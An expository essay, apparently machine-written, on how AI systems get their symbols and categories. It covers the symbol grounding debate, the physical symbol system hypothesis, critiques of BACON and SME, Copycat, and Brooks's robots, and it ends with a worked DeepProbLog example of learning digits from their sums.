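# Fixed symbols in AI systems and the learning of categories from sense data

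## Symbols, categories and concepts

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs apply explicit rules to discrete tokens. Such a program can plan a delivery route or check a contract against a regulation, and a person can read each step of its reasoning. Cameras and microphones produce long lists of numbers, which must be turned into tokens before any rule can apply. Usually, people write the list of tokens in advance and then train a neural network to sort the sense data into them. Researchers call the result a neuro-symbolic system because it combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. They have argued for decades about whether a machine that must form its own categories could work this way, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

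A robot that tidies a kitchen might have a planning program that contains the tokens `cup`, `plate` and `table`, and rules that mention them. Each token is a *symbol*, a discrete item that rules or a program can operate on. Its spelling is arbitrary, so the programmer could replace `cup` with `s17` throughout without changing what the robot does. A *predicate* is a symbol that is true or false of one or more objects. For example, `on(x, table)` is true of the blue mug when it is on the table and false when it is in the sink. `cup` also works as a predicate when the program checks whether an object is a cup. The planner's *vocabulary* is the full set of symbols available to it.

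A *category* is a set of inputs or objects that a system treats alike, whether or not the set has a name. An example is all the camera images that make a robot open its gripper to eight centimetres. A *concept* is a category together with the ability to use it in prediction, reasoning or action. A robot that only prints `cup` for pictures of cups has the category. One that also turns cups upright before filling them, and moves more slowly when carrying a full one, is much closer to having the concept. Papers on neuro-symbolic systems use "concept" more loosely, for any symbol that the network predicts, so a high "concept accuracy" in such a paper means only that the network produced the right symbols.

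### From 150,528 numbers to one label

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the image can be treated as a single point in a space with 150,528 axes. A space with many axes is called "high-dimensional". *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), the paper that led most of computer vision to adopt neural networks, describes a network that takes an image of this size and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. A team at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. On test images its top label was wrong 37.5% of the time, against 45.7% for the best earlier method, and by 2015 later networks had cut error rates by a further factor of three.

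The network discards nearly all the information in an image when it assigns a label. Specifying one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the raw image, at eight bits per number, takes about 1.2 million. Each labelled photograph therefore provides only about 10 bits to constrain the network's 60 million adjustable parameters, and the team had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the examples to keep the network from merely memorizing them.

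This works partly because photographs occupy almost none of the space of possible images. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, the collection used in the Toronto experiment, meaning the number of variables needed to describe its images. They got between 26 and 43, depending on the settings of the estimate. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with the square of the radius on a flat sheet, with the cube in a solid block, and so on, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, which may not hold for photographs. As a check, they ran it on artificial dog pictures from a generator restricted to ten free variables, and the estimates were around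 ten. They also found that networks needed more examples as the intrinsic dimension rose, while making the images bigger without adding variety had little effect.

A learner therefore has to handle a few dozen directions of variation instead of 150,528, which makes categories learnable but doesn't determine which ones to learn. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the data equally well. The Toronto network had such a bias because its convolutional design built in the assumptions that nearby pixels depend on each other and that the same kinds of pattern appear throughout an image.

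### Vocabulary, grounding and theory

A claim that an AI system "learned its concepts" could concern any of three questions. The *vocabulary* question is which symbols exist. The *grounding* question is which inputs activate each symbol. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the sense data or things in the world it stands for. The *theory* question is which rules connect the symbols, such as the rule that a cup is no longer on the table once a robot's gripper has lifted it.

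A kitchen robot can fail in different ways. It may have no symbol for a bowl, it may activate the symbol `cup` for a flowerpot, or it may have a rule that sends plates to the oven. More training pictures of cups and flowerpots will correct only the second fault.

A similar division already exists in AI. *Grounding From an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (Bajaj, Shalin and colleagues, 2024) describes frameworks that store three items for each category: its name, or designator; an epistemological representation, for recognizing instances; and an inferential representation, which holds encyclopedic knowledge about the category and its members. The match is close, but a designator only names a category that somebody has already picked out, so it doesn't address the vocabulary question of how categories are picked out.

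People and learning can divide the work in several ways.

| System | Vocabulary | Grounding | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded planner | People | People, who write the detection code or type in the state of the world | People |
| Classifier joined to rules | People | Learning, from examples that people label or from correct final answers | People |
| System that invents predicates | Learning, usually on top of a few symbols that people supply | Learning for the new predicates | Learning |

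In *predicate invention*, shown in the bottom row, a learning system creates a predicate that it was not given. Even then, people choose the form that a new predicate may take, so people contribute something in every cell marked "learning".

Like "learned", "fixed" can mean several things. A vocabulary can have a fixed number of symbols, as in a classifier with 1,000 outputs, which cannot produce a 1,001st. Its names can also be fixed, which matters to people who read the rules but doesn't affect a planner, which could run just as well on `s17`. The grounding of a symbol can change even when the list of symbols does not. If the robot's owner photographs her new enamel mugs and retrains the detector on them, `cup` covers more objects than it did before.

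Systems also differ in when their vocabulary is fixed. The Toronto team trained one version of its network on roughly 22,000 categories before adapting it to the 1,000 used in a contest, so the network's features first formed under a much longer list than its final one. People chose both lists before training on them. In other systems the vocabulary forms during training and engineers freeze it only before deployment, which leaves the user with a closed list that no person drew up. A list can also stay open while the system is in use. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of a survey drone that meets an object it cannot identify and asks its human operator about it. They call this dynamic grounding, as opposed to static grounding, where the system can only consult an unchanging store of knowledge. The term *fixed vocabulary*, used without qualification, refers only to symbols that people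 choose beforehand and the system cannot extend.

### Harnad's problem and his proposal

A programmer who reads `cup` on a screen thinks of cups. The symbol grounding problem is the question of whether the token is about cups for the robot too, or only for the programmer. In *The symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings. She could become expert at which strings go with which and still have no idea which of them meant "horse". The example draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a thought experiment about a man who produces correct Chinese replies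 by following a manual and understands none of them.

To avoid defining symbols only by other symbols, Harnad proposed building them from the bottom up on two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. *Iconic representations* are analogues of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. For the kitchen robot, these would be something like stored camera images of a cup from various sides. They let the robot judge how alike two inputs are. *Categorical representations* are feature detectors, some innate and some learned, that pick out what stays constant across the projections of a category and ignore the rest. The elementary symbols are names for these categories. Further symbols come from combining the elementary ones in strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". If `plate` and `small` are grounded, "a saucer is a plate that is small" gives the robot a usable symbol for saucers before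 it has encountered one.

Harnad proposed connectionism, then the name for modelling the mind with neural networks, as the mechanism that learns the constant features. This looks much like the modern *perception-to-symbol pipeline*, in which a neural network (the *concept extractor*) turns raw input into values of a fixed vocabulary and a reasoner then works on the symbols alone. But Harnad ruled out an autonomous symbolic module. In his model, the underlying icons and detectors would keep constraining what the system does with its symbols. In the pipeline, perceptual detail has no further effect once the symbol is produced, so the rules treat a cracked cup and an intact one as the same `cup`.

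### Can a designed system have meanings of its own?

Harnad's scheme needs categories for the detectors to detect. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi (2005) asked where these categories come from. They reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and found that all eight failed what they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, nobody may pre-install semantic resources in the agent, and nobody who already understands meanings may upload them from outside. The agent may have its own computing power, sensors, motors and learning procedures, as long as none of these is already semantic.

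Taddeo and Floridi argue against Harnad using an imaginary robot, PERC, which has a video camera and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If PERC's network learns under supervision, people select the training set and provide the feedback, so the grounding comes from those people. If it learns without supervision, it looks for structure in the data by itself, but they hold that it still needs biases and feature detectors hard-coded by a designer, and that a person must check afterwards whether the structure makes sense. Letting one particular horse stand for all horses does not help, since PERC has no basis for treating the horse's four legs, rather than its whiteness, as relevant.

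The objection is convincing for supervised learning, because a classifier that learned `cup` from pictures people had labelled "cup" got its category from those people. It is weaker for unsupervised learning, where it depends on treating a built-in bias as a semantic resource. Any learner needs some inductive bias to prefer one generalization to another, so if biases count as semantic, the condition rules out all learning, even by the Toronto network, which makes only a modest assumption about neighbouring pixels. If biases do not count, the objection rests only on the human check at the end, and a robot could do without that check if its categories worked well enough in the kitchen.

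Taddeo and Floridi believed they could meet the condition themselves. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) they describe FOTOC, a robot made of two coupled machines. One moves around a laboratory and senses light and dark, and each kind of action or perception puts it into a characteristic internal state. The other takes those states as data and attaches symbols to them. The first meaning of a symbol is an internal state of the robot, such as the state it enters in any dark place. The process involves no goal, and they conclude that nobody has supplied a meaning from outside.

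Müller (2015) objects in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that FOTOC has no goals. Without them it cannot succeed or fail, so it cannot use a symbol rightly or wrongly, and it has no more claim to meaning than a sunflower that turns with the sun. If it did have goals, something built in would mark certain data as worth keeping, which is the same objection Taddeo and Floridi had raised to rival robots. They appeal to an evolutionary scenario to explain how a population of such agents might develop semantic abilities, but Müller observes that evolution works through innateness, which their condition seems to forbid.

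Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, had earlier posed a more general dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, the meaning was there from the start. If it computes over meaningless ones, it has no intentional processes (mental processes that are about something), and without them grounding can never begin. This last claim is open to doubt, because training a network ties tokens to images by adjusting numerical weights, and nothing in that procedure has to be about anything. Training can therefore begin to connect symbols to sense data without intentional processes, though whether such a connection amounts to meaning is a further question.

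Probably no designed system can meet the condition if it is read strictly. Animals probably can't either, since they are born with goals, and Harnad's own account allows for innate detectors. The condition is more useful for listing what a system's designers put in than for passing or failing the system outright. A robot given only a preference for unbroken crockery relies less on its designers than one given the word `cup` and ten thousand pictures.

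The roboticist Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the problem was solved. His evidence was robots with bodies and sensors that build their own links between objects, concepts and symbols and use them to communicate, with no human intervention once an experiment begins. Müller objects that people still define what counts as successful communication, but he thinks Steels has an answer to one version of the problem. Müller separates an "easy" problem, how to reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial agents, from a "hard" one, how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which he takes to involve conscious experience.

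Much of the recent argument about language models concerns the hard problem. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which Floridi co-wrote, holds that these models bypass the grounding problem without solving it, because they work on text whose human authors had already connected their words to the world. It applies the same conclusion to robots and to models that process images, arguing that a camera file is another representation and no substitute for experience. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, suggests that grounding may require only the right patterns of co-occurrence between words, caused in the right way, though it does not claim to work out the solution in detail.

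If grounding requires conscious experience, better cameras and larger training sets will never ground `cup`, and neither would a vocabulary the robot invented for itself. Engineering choices make a difference to the easy problem. They affect whether the robot applies `cup` to a cup that nobody photographed, and whether it can add a symbol for something in the kitchen that its makers left off the list.

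## The assumption that symbols come ready-made

Most early AI programs had no cameras or microphones. Programmers typed in the symbols, so nobody had to ask how a machine might have arrived at them. Newell and Simon made the classic case for starting from symbols in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into larger structures ("expressions"), and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions.

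Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that a large enough system of this kind can act intelligently if somebody organizes it in the right way. They presented this as an empirical generalization, comparable to the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and accepted that it could be false. They supported it by citing programs that played chess at the level of competent amateurs, simulations of people who thought aloud while solving problems, and the lack of any equally precise rival theory. Neural networks have since become a precise rival, although some researchers argue that large ones develop symbol-like abilities.

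The hypothesis does not require a fixed vocabulary. Newell and Simon hold that an expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. They add that a symbol may designate any expression, and that the system can keep creating expressions practically without limit. A machine that invented all its symbols would therefore still satisfy the definition. Ready-made symbols entered through their account of problem solving, in which a program searches a "problem space" for a solution. This space is a set of symbol structures able to represent every situation in the problem, including the start and the goal, and in practice researchers wrote it themselves.

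### Where the list is complete

Ready-made symbols work well for some tasks. A chess position consists of which piece stands on which of 64 squares, plus a few facts such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. Nothing else affects which moves are legal. Once a camera has read the board and supplied this information, the program that chooses the moves can ignore whether the pieces are ivory or plastic. Formal proof is similar, since the validity of each line depends only on the form of the lines before it.

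Separating perception from reasoning also makes engineering easier. Engineers can replace the camera without rewriting the rules, and when the program makes a bad move, they can check whether the error came from reading the board or evaluating the position. Newell and Simon reported that programs with a complex perceptual "front end", such as robots and speech recognizers, were still far below human level. They attributed part of the human advantage to the special parallel machinery of the eye and ear. On that view, perception is a difficult component that engineers can add later, and image classifiers like the Toronto network have since supplied much of it.

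Even in chess, though, experts see a position as patterns rather than as a list of pieces and squares. Research on chess masters suggested that they recognize about 50,000 patterns, each of which brings plausible moves to mind. Every pattern can be defined by pieces and squares, but none of them appear in the rules of chess, and a program without them has to compensate by searching through possible moves.

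Newell and Simon give a purer example. Dominoes that each cover two squares can cover a 64-square checkerboard exactly, but without two diagonally opposite corners, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered by 31 dominoes. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and each domino must cover one of each. A program that represents each square only by its row and column could try arrangements for an astronomically long time. It could have defined colour by whether the row and column numbers add up to an even number, but nothing in its representation singled out that property from the endless others it could have defined. Newell and Simon called the discovery of good representations "largely unexplored territory" and expected researchers to take it up in the following decade.

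### The critique by Chalmers, French and Hofstadter

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, use "high-level perception" for the process of making sense of complex data at an abstract, conceptual level, from recognizing an object to understanding one political scandal in terms of another. They argue that AI researchers still bypass this process by giving a program a description that already contains the distinctions it needs. In their view, choosing those distinctions is much of the intellectual work, so a program that starts after the choice gives a distorted picture of how people think. They also argue that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, because the right description depends on the context in which it is used. They therefore reject the possible defense that a separate "representation module"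 will one day produce such descriptions from raw data.

One of their targets was BACON, a series of programs that Simon built with Pat Langley and other colleagues to model scientific discovery. BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from two columns of numbers, each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to orbit the sun (T), with the Earth's values set to 1. It relied on a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law.

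| Planet | D | T | D/T | D²/T | D³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and T rise together, so the program computes D/T. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/T. D²/T rises as D/T falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/T², which is the same for all three planets to within about 0.1%.

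Kepler had to work out the numbers in these columns from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records, which listed directions in the sky at particular times. Seen from the Earth, Mars comes back to the point opposite the sun about every 780 days. To calculate its true period of 687 days, or 1.881 years, an astronomer has to assume that the Earth also moves round the sun and correct for that motion. The distances depend on the same assumption. Kepler compared sightings of Mars made 687 days apart, when Mars was back at the same place but the Earth was not, and worked out where the two lines of sight crossed. He also had to decide what "distance" meant, because he had found that orbits are ellipses and a planet's distance from the sun keeps changing. The law holds for the average of the greatest and least distances. If he had used each planet's closest approach to the sun, scaled so that the Earth's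 was 1, the values in the last column would have been about 0.78 for Mars and 0.91 for Jupiter, and BACON would not have found a law.

Chalmers and colleagues accuse BACON's makers of "20-20 hindsight", and they are right about the columns of data, because choosing the variables was a large part of Kepler's achievement. BACON models a smaller part, the search for a law relating those variables, but that was hard too. Kepler was already comparing periods with distances in 1596, using figures close to the modern ones, and he found the law only in 1618. BACON's rules show how a short, systematic search can get from such figures to the law, though it helps that its makers knew ratios and products would be enough.

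### The structure-mapping engine

The other main target was the structure-mapping engine, or SME, a program that finds analogies. It takes two descriptions, written as statements with predicates, and looks for the best way to line them up. A simplified pair might look like this:

`cause(greater(pressure(tank1), pressure(tank2)), flow(liquid, tank1, tank2))`

`greater(temperature(brick), temperature(water))`

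SME first proposes matches between individual statements. The two `greater` statements can match because their predicates are identical. SME may also match different functions, such as `pressure` and `temperature`, if this allows a larger structure to line up. SME then discards inconsistent matches. Each item can have only one partner, and if two statements match, the things they are about must match too, so `tank1` goes with `brick` and `tank2` with `water`. SME ranks the remaining mappings, placing those that connect whole systems of relations above those that connect isolated facts. Finally, it carries over from the first description what the second lacks. Here it would infer that the difference in temperature causes something to flow from the brick to the water.

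The result depends heavily on how someone wrote the input. If the second description had read `hotter(brick, water)`, the basic matching step would have found no match. Chalmers and colleagues say that the designers of SME's inputs made many such choices, that the results are highly sensitive to them, and that in every published example the choices were just right for the analogy.

Two of SME's designers, Forbus and Gentner, answered them at length with colleagues in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They agree that the results of a comparison depend crucially on the representations, but deny that the inputs contain only what the analogy needs. They say SME's descriptions usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program picks its answer from a much larger set of candidates. Some descriptions have also been very large, and some were written by other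 programs for other purposes.

Their best example is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME as a component. PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It first tried to explain the changes with its existing physical theories, but none of them covered heat. It then searched its memory for a similar pattern of behaviour and found a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal. Using SME's mapping, it created a new process, `PROCESS-1`, in which temperature corresponds to pressure. It still had to work out what, if anything, corresponded to the liquid and its path.

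PHINEAS therefore added a symbol that nobody had given it, which counts against the idea that such programs only rearrange what people put in. But people had supplied `temperature` in the starting description, after they had learned to measure it with thermometers and, through the chemist Joseph Black's work in the eighteenth century, to distinguish it clearly from the quantity of heat in a body.

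### Could a separate module write the description?

Chalmers and colleagues think that a module built to write SME's inputs from raw data would fail, and they use DNA to explain why. Comparing DNA to a zip relies on the fact that its two strands separate, but the strands hardly matter when comparing it to the source code of a program, which relies on the fact that DNA stores instructions. They conclude that no single, rigid representation can serve both comparisons.

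But they also allow that a person probably has one rich representation of DNA in long-term memory and uses different parts of it in different contexts. A module could try to supply a similar representation and let the reasoner select from it. This would work as long as the representation already included whatever a later context required.

Perception and reasoning could also take turns. Forbus and colleagues distinguish a strict sequence, in which perception finishes before reasoning starts, from one in which separate processes alternate in building and using representations. They say that the strict sequence their critics attack is a straw man, and they offer PHINEAS as a case of alternation. Newell and Simon had already described an earlier example, HEARSAY, a speech-understanding program that worked at the levels of sounds, words, grammar and meaning in parallel. Each level posted its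 guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could use them to rule out alternatives. A guess about the meaning of a sentence could therefore change which words the program recognized, although the levels remained separate pieces of software.

The dependence on context counts against any design in which information travels only from perception to reasoning, though it does not show that the two are inseparable in principle. If all the mugs in the kitchen are dirty, for example, a clean jam jar will do as a cup. A detector that works from the image alone will label the jar `jar`, and a planner that receives only the label can't make the detector re-examine the jar. A programmer could add the predicate `can_hold_a_drink`, but that would solve only this problem, and similar problems would still need a programmer to solve them.

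### Copycat

Besides their criticism, Chalmers and colleagues put forward Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, as a model in which perception and analogy work together. Copycat solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as what `ijk` should change to if `abc` changes to `abd`. Most people answer `ijl`. For `mrrjjj` the obvious answer is `mrrkkk`, which replaces the last group of letters with its successor. But m, r and j are not consecutive letters as a, b and c are, and somebody who notices that the groups have lengths of one, two and three may instead answer `mrrjjjj`, which extends the last group to four.

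Copycat discovers that group lengths matter, although they are not part of its input. It does this by running many small pieces of code, called "codelets", in a partly random order. One codelet might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, another might combine them into a group, and others can break up a group that no longer fits. When a structure appears, related concepts become more active, which makes the program more likely to look for further examples. As the structures begin to fit together, the program becomes less likely to take them apart. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, describe this as concepts emerging as relevant under pressure from the context.

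Copycat's defenders chose its tiny world deliberately. They considered real-world perception too difficult for the time being, and thought a carefully simplified world would at least let them study the interaction they cared about. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it exposes them to their own objection. Programmers wrote both the codelets and the list of concepts, such as "successor" and "group", that the program can activate. The program also receives letters as input and doesn't have to recognize them from marks on paper. Forbus and colleagues point out that SME has worked with descriptions far larger than any that Copycat handles.

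Copycat chooses among concepts according to context, which is an advance over a program with one fixed description, but it never acquires a concept that its programmers left out. If a puzzle depended on which letters contain a closed loop, as a, b and d do, Copycat could not detect this. PHINEAS, which came from the camp being criticized, did more to acquire new concepts. The argument from context supports choosing flexibly among the concepts a system already has, and a system could become very good at that without gaining any new ones.

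### Replacing the names with codes

Readers of a program can easily overestimate what it does, because the names of its symbols mean something to them. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop `UNDERSTAND` has assumed what he needs to show, and he is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott advised calling the loop `G0034` and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood something. Mitchell later included the same mistake in a list of fallacies about AI, as *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

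The test is easy to apply to the kitchen robot, which runs as well on `s17` as on `cup`. A rule that a dirty cup on the table should go in the sink might become "if `g1(g2, g3)` and `g4(g2)`, then `g5(g2, g6)`". A reader could no longer tell what the rule was about. Only the pattern in which the symbols occur would remain, along with any connections from the symbols to the camera and the gripper. If those connections exist, someone who watched the robot for a few minutes could work out that `g2` meant a cup.

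BACON has no such connections. If its columns are renamed `G1` and `G2`, its output is that `G1³/G2²` is constant. The arithmetic is still correct, but nothing in it concerns planets. SME also produces the same mapping after a consistent change of names, and Hofstadter's group criticized it for this. But Copycat would run just as well if its programmers renamed "successor" `SIGMA`. Hofstadter's answer was that an alert observer would notice when `SIGMA` became active and work out what it stood for. This is a fair answer, although the observer would be watching a response to letters that a person had typed in.

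`PROCESS-1` is unusual because the program chose an arbitrary name, and Forbus and colleagues then called the process heat flow "for simplicity". Their name is reasonable, since the new process links temperatures as liquid flow links pressures. This part of PHINEAS passes McDermott's test, which removes the meaning that the reader was supplying but can't show whether a symbol is grounded.

### Brooks's robots and the replies to them

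The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the problem began before researchers chose their symbols, when they decided which details of a scene to leave out. His example in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) is a puzzle of the kind planning programs then solved, in which a hungry person has a chair and some bananas hang out of reach. The researcher gave the program tokens such as `PERSON`, `CHAIR` and `BANANAS` rather than a photograph of the room, and added the fact that a person can stand on a chair. Real chairs vary in height, shape and strength. Brooks considers deciding that such details don't matter the hard part of the problem, and once the researcher has done it, the program only has to search.

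Brooks instead built simple but complete robots and let them deal with the world directly. He gave them no central model of their surroundings, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". His robot Allen had three layers of control. The first kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it to explore distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors through simple circuits, without using symbols for objects such as chairs.

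The designers still made choices. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, observes that the behaviour Brooks described as emergent was clearly part of its makers' control design. Another of the robots, Toto, built a graph of the places it had visited and could locate itself on it, so the graph was effectively a map. Müller concludes that what Brooks really rejected was central control, and that his robots contain about as much representation as traditional AI does. Somebody also had to decide which few bits of sensor data each circuit would sample, and those choices give the robot categories even if no program names them.

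Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepts that a surprising amount of skilled behaviour needs no concepts, but doubts that doing without them will get robots much further than insects. For him, having the concept "red" means being able to find what red things have in common across different settings and to combine the concept with others, so that someone who has seen only red apples can think about red paint. Taking advice and recalling similar cases depend on this ability. Using concepts need not be slow, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. Kirsh makes a good case that robots will eventually need concepts, but this doesn't answer Brooks's complaint about method, because a robot could need the concept of a chair whether or not a researcher can supply it by typing `CHAIR`.

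Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, questioned whether agents need bodies. He proposed studying complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, and described a "softbot" (software robot) for Unix. The softbot raised classical planning problems, such as how to act with incomplete information, without the cost and difficulty of robot hardware. Ready-made symbols fit such an environment because programmers built it out of discrete, named items such as files and directories. But even there, the symbols soon prove insufficient. Unix records who owns a file and when it was last changed, but not which of five similar files is the draft that the owner means to send.

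Brooks objected that researchers choose which objects to mention. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, went further in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). He argues that people and other agents divide the world into objects in the course of dealing with it, rather than finding it already divided, and he calls this "registration". He also warns of "inscription errors", in which a theorist builds his own way of dividing up the world into a system and later mistakes it for something he discovered there.

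One practical reply to Smith is that a household robot works for people. When its owner asks for a cup, the robot should divide the kitchen into objects roughly as she does, and a list written by people is a quick way to achieve that. Kirsh's account of concepts also implies that any system with predicates needs some division into individuals, since a predicate has to be true of something. But the useful division can change from one task to the next. A robot laying the table needs to treat a stack of six plates as six objects. When it returns them to the cupboard, it can carry the stack as a single object, but if its planner's list includes `plate` and not `stack`, it will make six trips.

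## Neural networks that turn sense data into fixed categories

A robot whose symbol list includes `plate` but not `stack` makes some extra trips, and many engineers would accept that in return for rules they can read. To connect the list to a camera, they usually use the perception-to-symbol pipeline, which has a concept extractor and a separate reasoner. Researchers have built several versions, which differ mostly in how the extractor learns what each symbol looks like.

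### From a camera image to a decision

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the steps with a simplified driving task. The input is a picture from a dashboard camera. The concept extractor, a neural network, gives a probability for each of three symbols, `green_light`, `red_light` and `pedestrian`. For one picture these might be 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. People wrote a background rule that requires the car to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian and lets it go otherwise. The reasoner, which receives the probabilities but not the picture, applies this rule to them. If the symbols are independent, the chance that the picture contains neither a red light nor a pedestrian is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, so the car should stop with probability 0.92.

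A simpler design rounds each probability to true or false before reasoning starts. It gives the same answer here, but it can go wrong when the extractor is unsure. If `red_light` and `pedestrian` both had a probability of 0.4, rounding would make both false and the car would go, even though the probabilities imply a 64% chance that it should stop (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64).

Engineers can train the extractor separately from the rules. They label thousands of pictures for red lights and pedestrians, train a classifier on them, freeze its weights and then attach the rules. The rules therefore do not affect what activates `red_light`, and a driving mistake does not change the classifier until somebody retrains it.

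They can also train the extractor from the final answer. Each training picture is labeled only with the correct decision, stop or go, and the training procedure adjusts the network until the rules produce that decision. Marconato and colleagues say that most systems of this kind learn this way, because labels for every symbol can be expensive. A log of a careful human driver's actions would supply the decisions at little extra cost. But the pictures have no labels for symbols such as a red light, so the network may learn a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong grounding of the symbols that still gives correct final answers.

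### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language of the same name, perhaps the best-known system that learns from final answers. The language extends ProbLog, an older language in which programmers attach probabilities to facts. A ProbLog program might give a burglary a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and state that either one sets off an alarm. If Mary has a 0.5 probability of hearing the alarm when it sounds, and phones if she hears it, ProbLog calculates the probability that she phones as 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply such probabilities in place of the programmer.

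The standard demonstration is a task in which the system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training examples state the sum and never the digits. The program needs only two lines:

```
nn(digit_net, [Image], D, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
sum(A, B, S) :- digit(A, D1), digit(B, D2), S is D1 + D2.
```

The first line connects the predicate `digit` to a network called `digit_net` and lists the fixed vocabulary, ten values, in square brackets. The network has to divide its probability among these ten values, whatever the image shows. The second line is the background rule, which defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

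To find the probability of an answer, the system adds up the probabilities of all the symbol assignments that the rules allow with it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over every assignment c that the rules allow together with y

Here x is the input, y is the answer, and c assigns a value to every symbol. If the rules allow several answers for one assignment, or forbid some assignments, the system also divides by a constant so that the answers' probabilities add up to 1. Addition doesn't require this division because every pair of digits has exactly one sum.

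Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 9, and the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. There are then four possible pairs of digits.

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 14 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 9 |

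Two of the assignments give a sum of 9, so P(sum = 9) = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If the training example is labeled with the sum 9, only these two remain possible. The first image is a 4 in the more likely one, so the probability that it is a 4 rises from 0.7 to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

Training moves the network towards these revised probabilities by minimizing the loss −log P(sum = 9), which is small when the network makes the correct sum likely. The digit network ends in a softmax, a function that turns ten raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the slope of the loss with respect to a digit's raw score is the digit's current probability minus its revised one. For "4" the slope is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so the next training step raises the score. For "9" it is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, so the step lowers the score. Labelling the image "90% a 4, 10% a 9" by hand would cause the same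 adjustment, so the addition rule has turned a label for the sum into approximate labels for the digits.

At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. A sum of 9 is useless at this stage because ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the first image could be any digit. But only 0 + 0 gives a sum of 0, so that sum labels both images. Once the network recognizes a 0, it can learn 1 from pairs that add up to 1, and so on upward. It also learns from 9 downward, starting with 9 + 9 = 18.

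Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared this method with an ordinary network that took both images as input and classified them directly into one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of new sums right and the ordinary network 93.5%. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%. With 300, they were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs at that size. The ordinary network has to learn to recognise about 100 combinations of digits, while `digit_net` only has to learn ten digits.

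The rules can also describe faults in the data. In another test, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the training sums with random numbers and gave the program an extra rule saying that a label might be random. With 80% of the labels replaced, this version got 73% of the test sums right, against 46% for the program without the extra rule and 9% for the ordinary network. It also correctly estimated the fraction of random labels.

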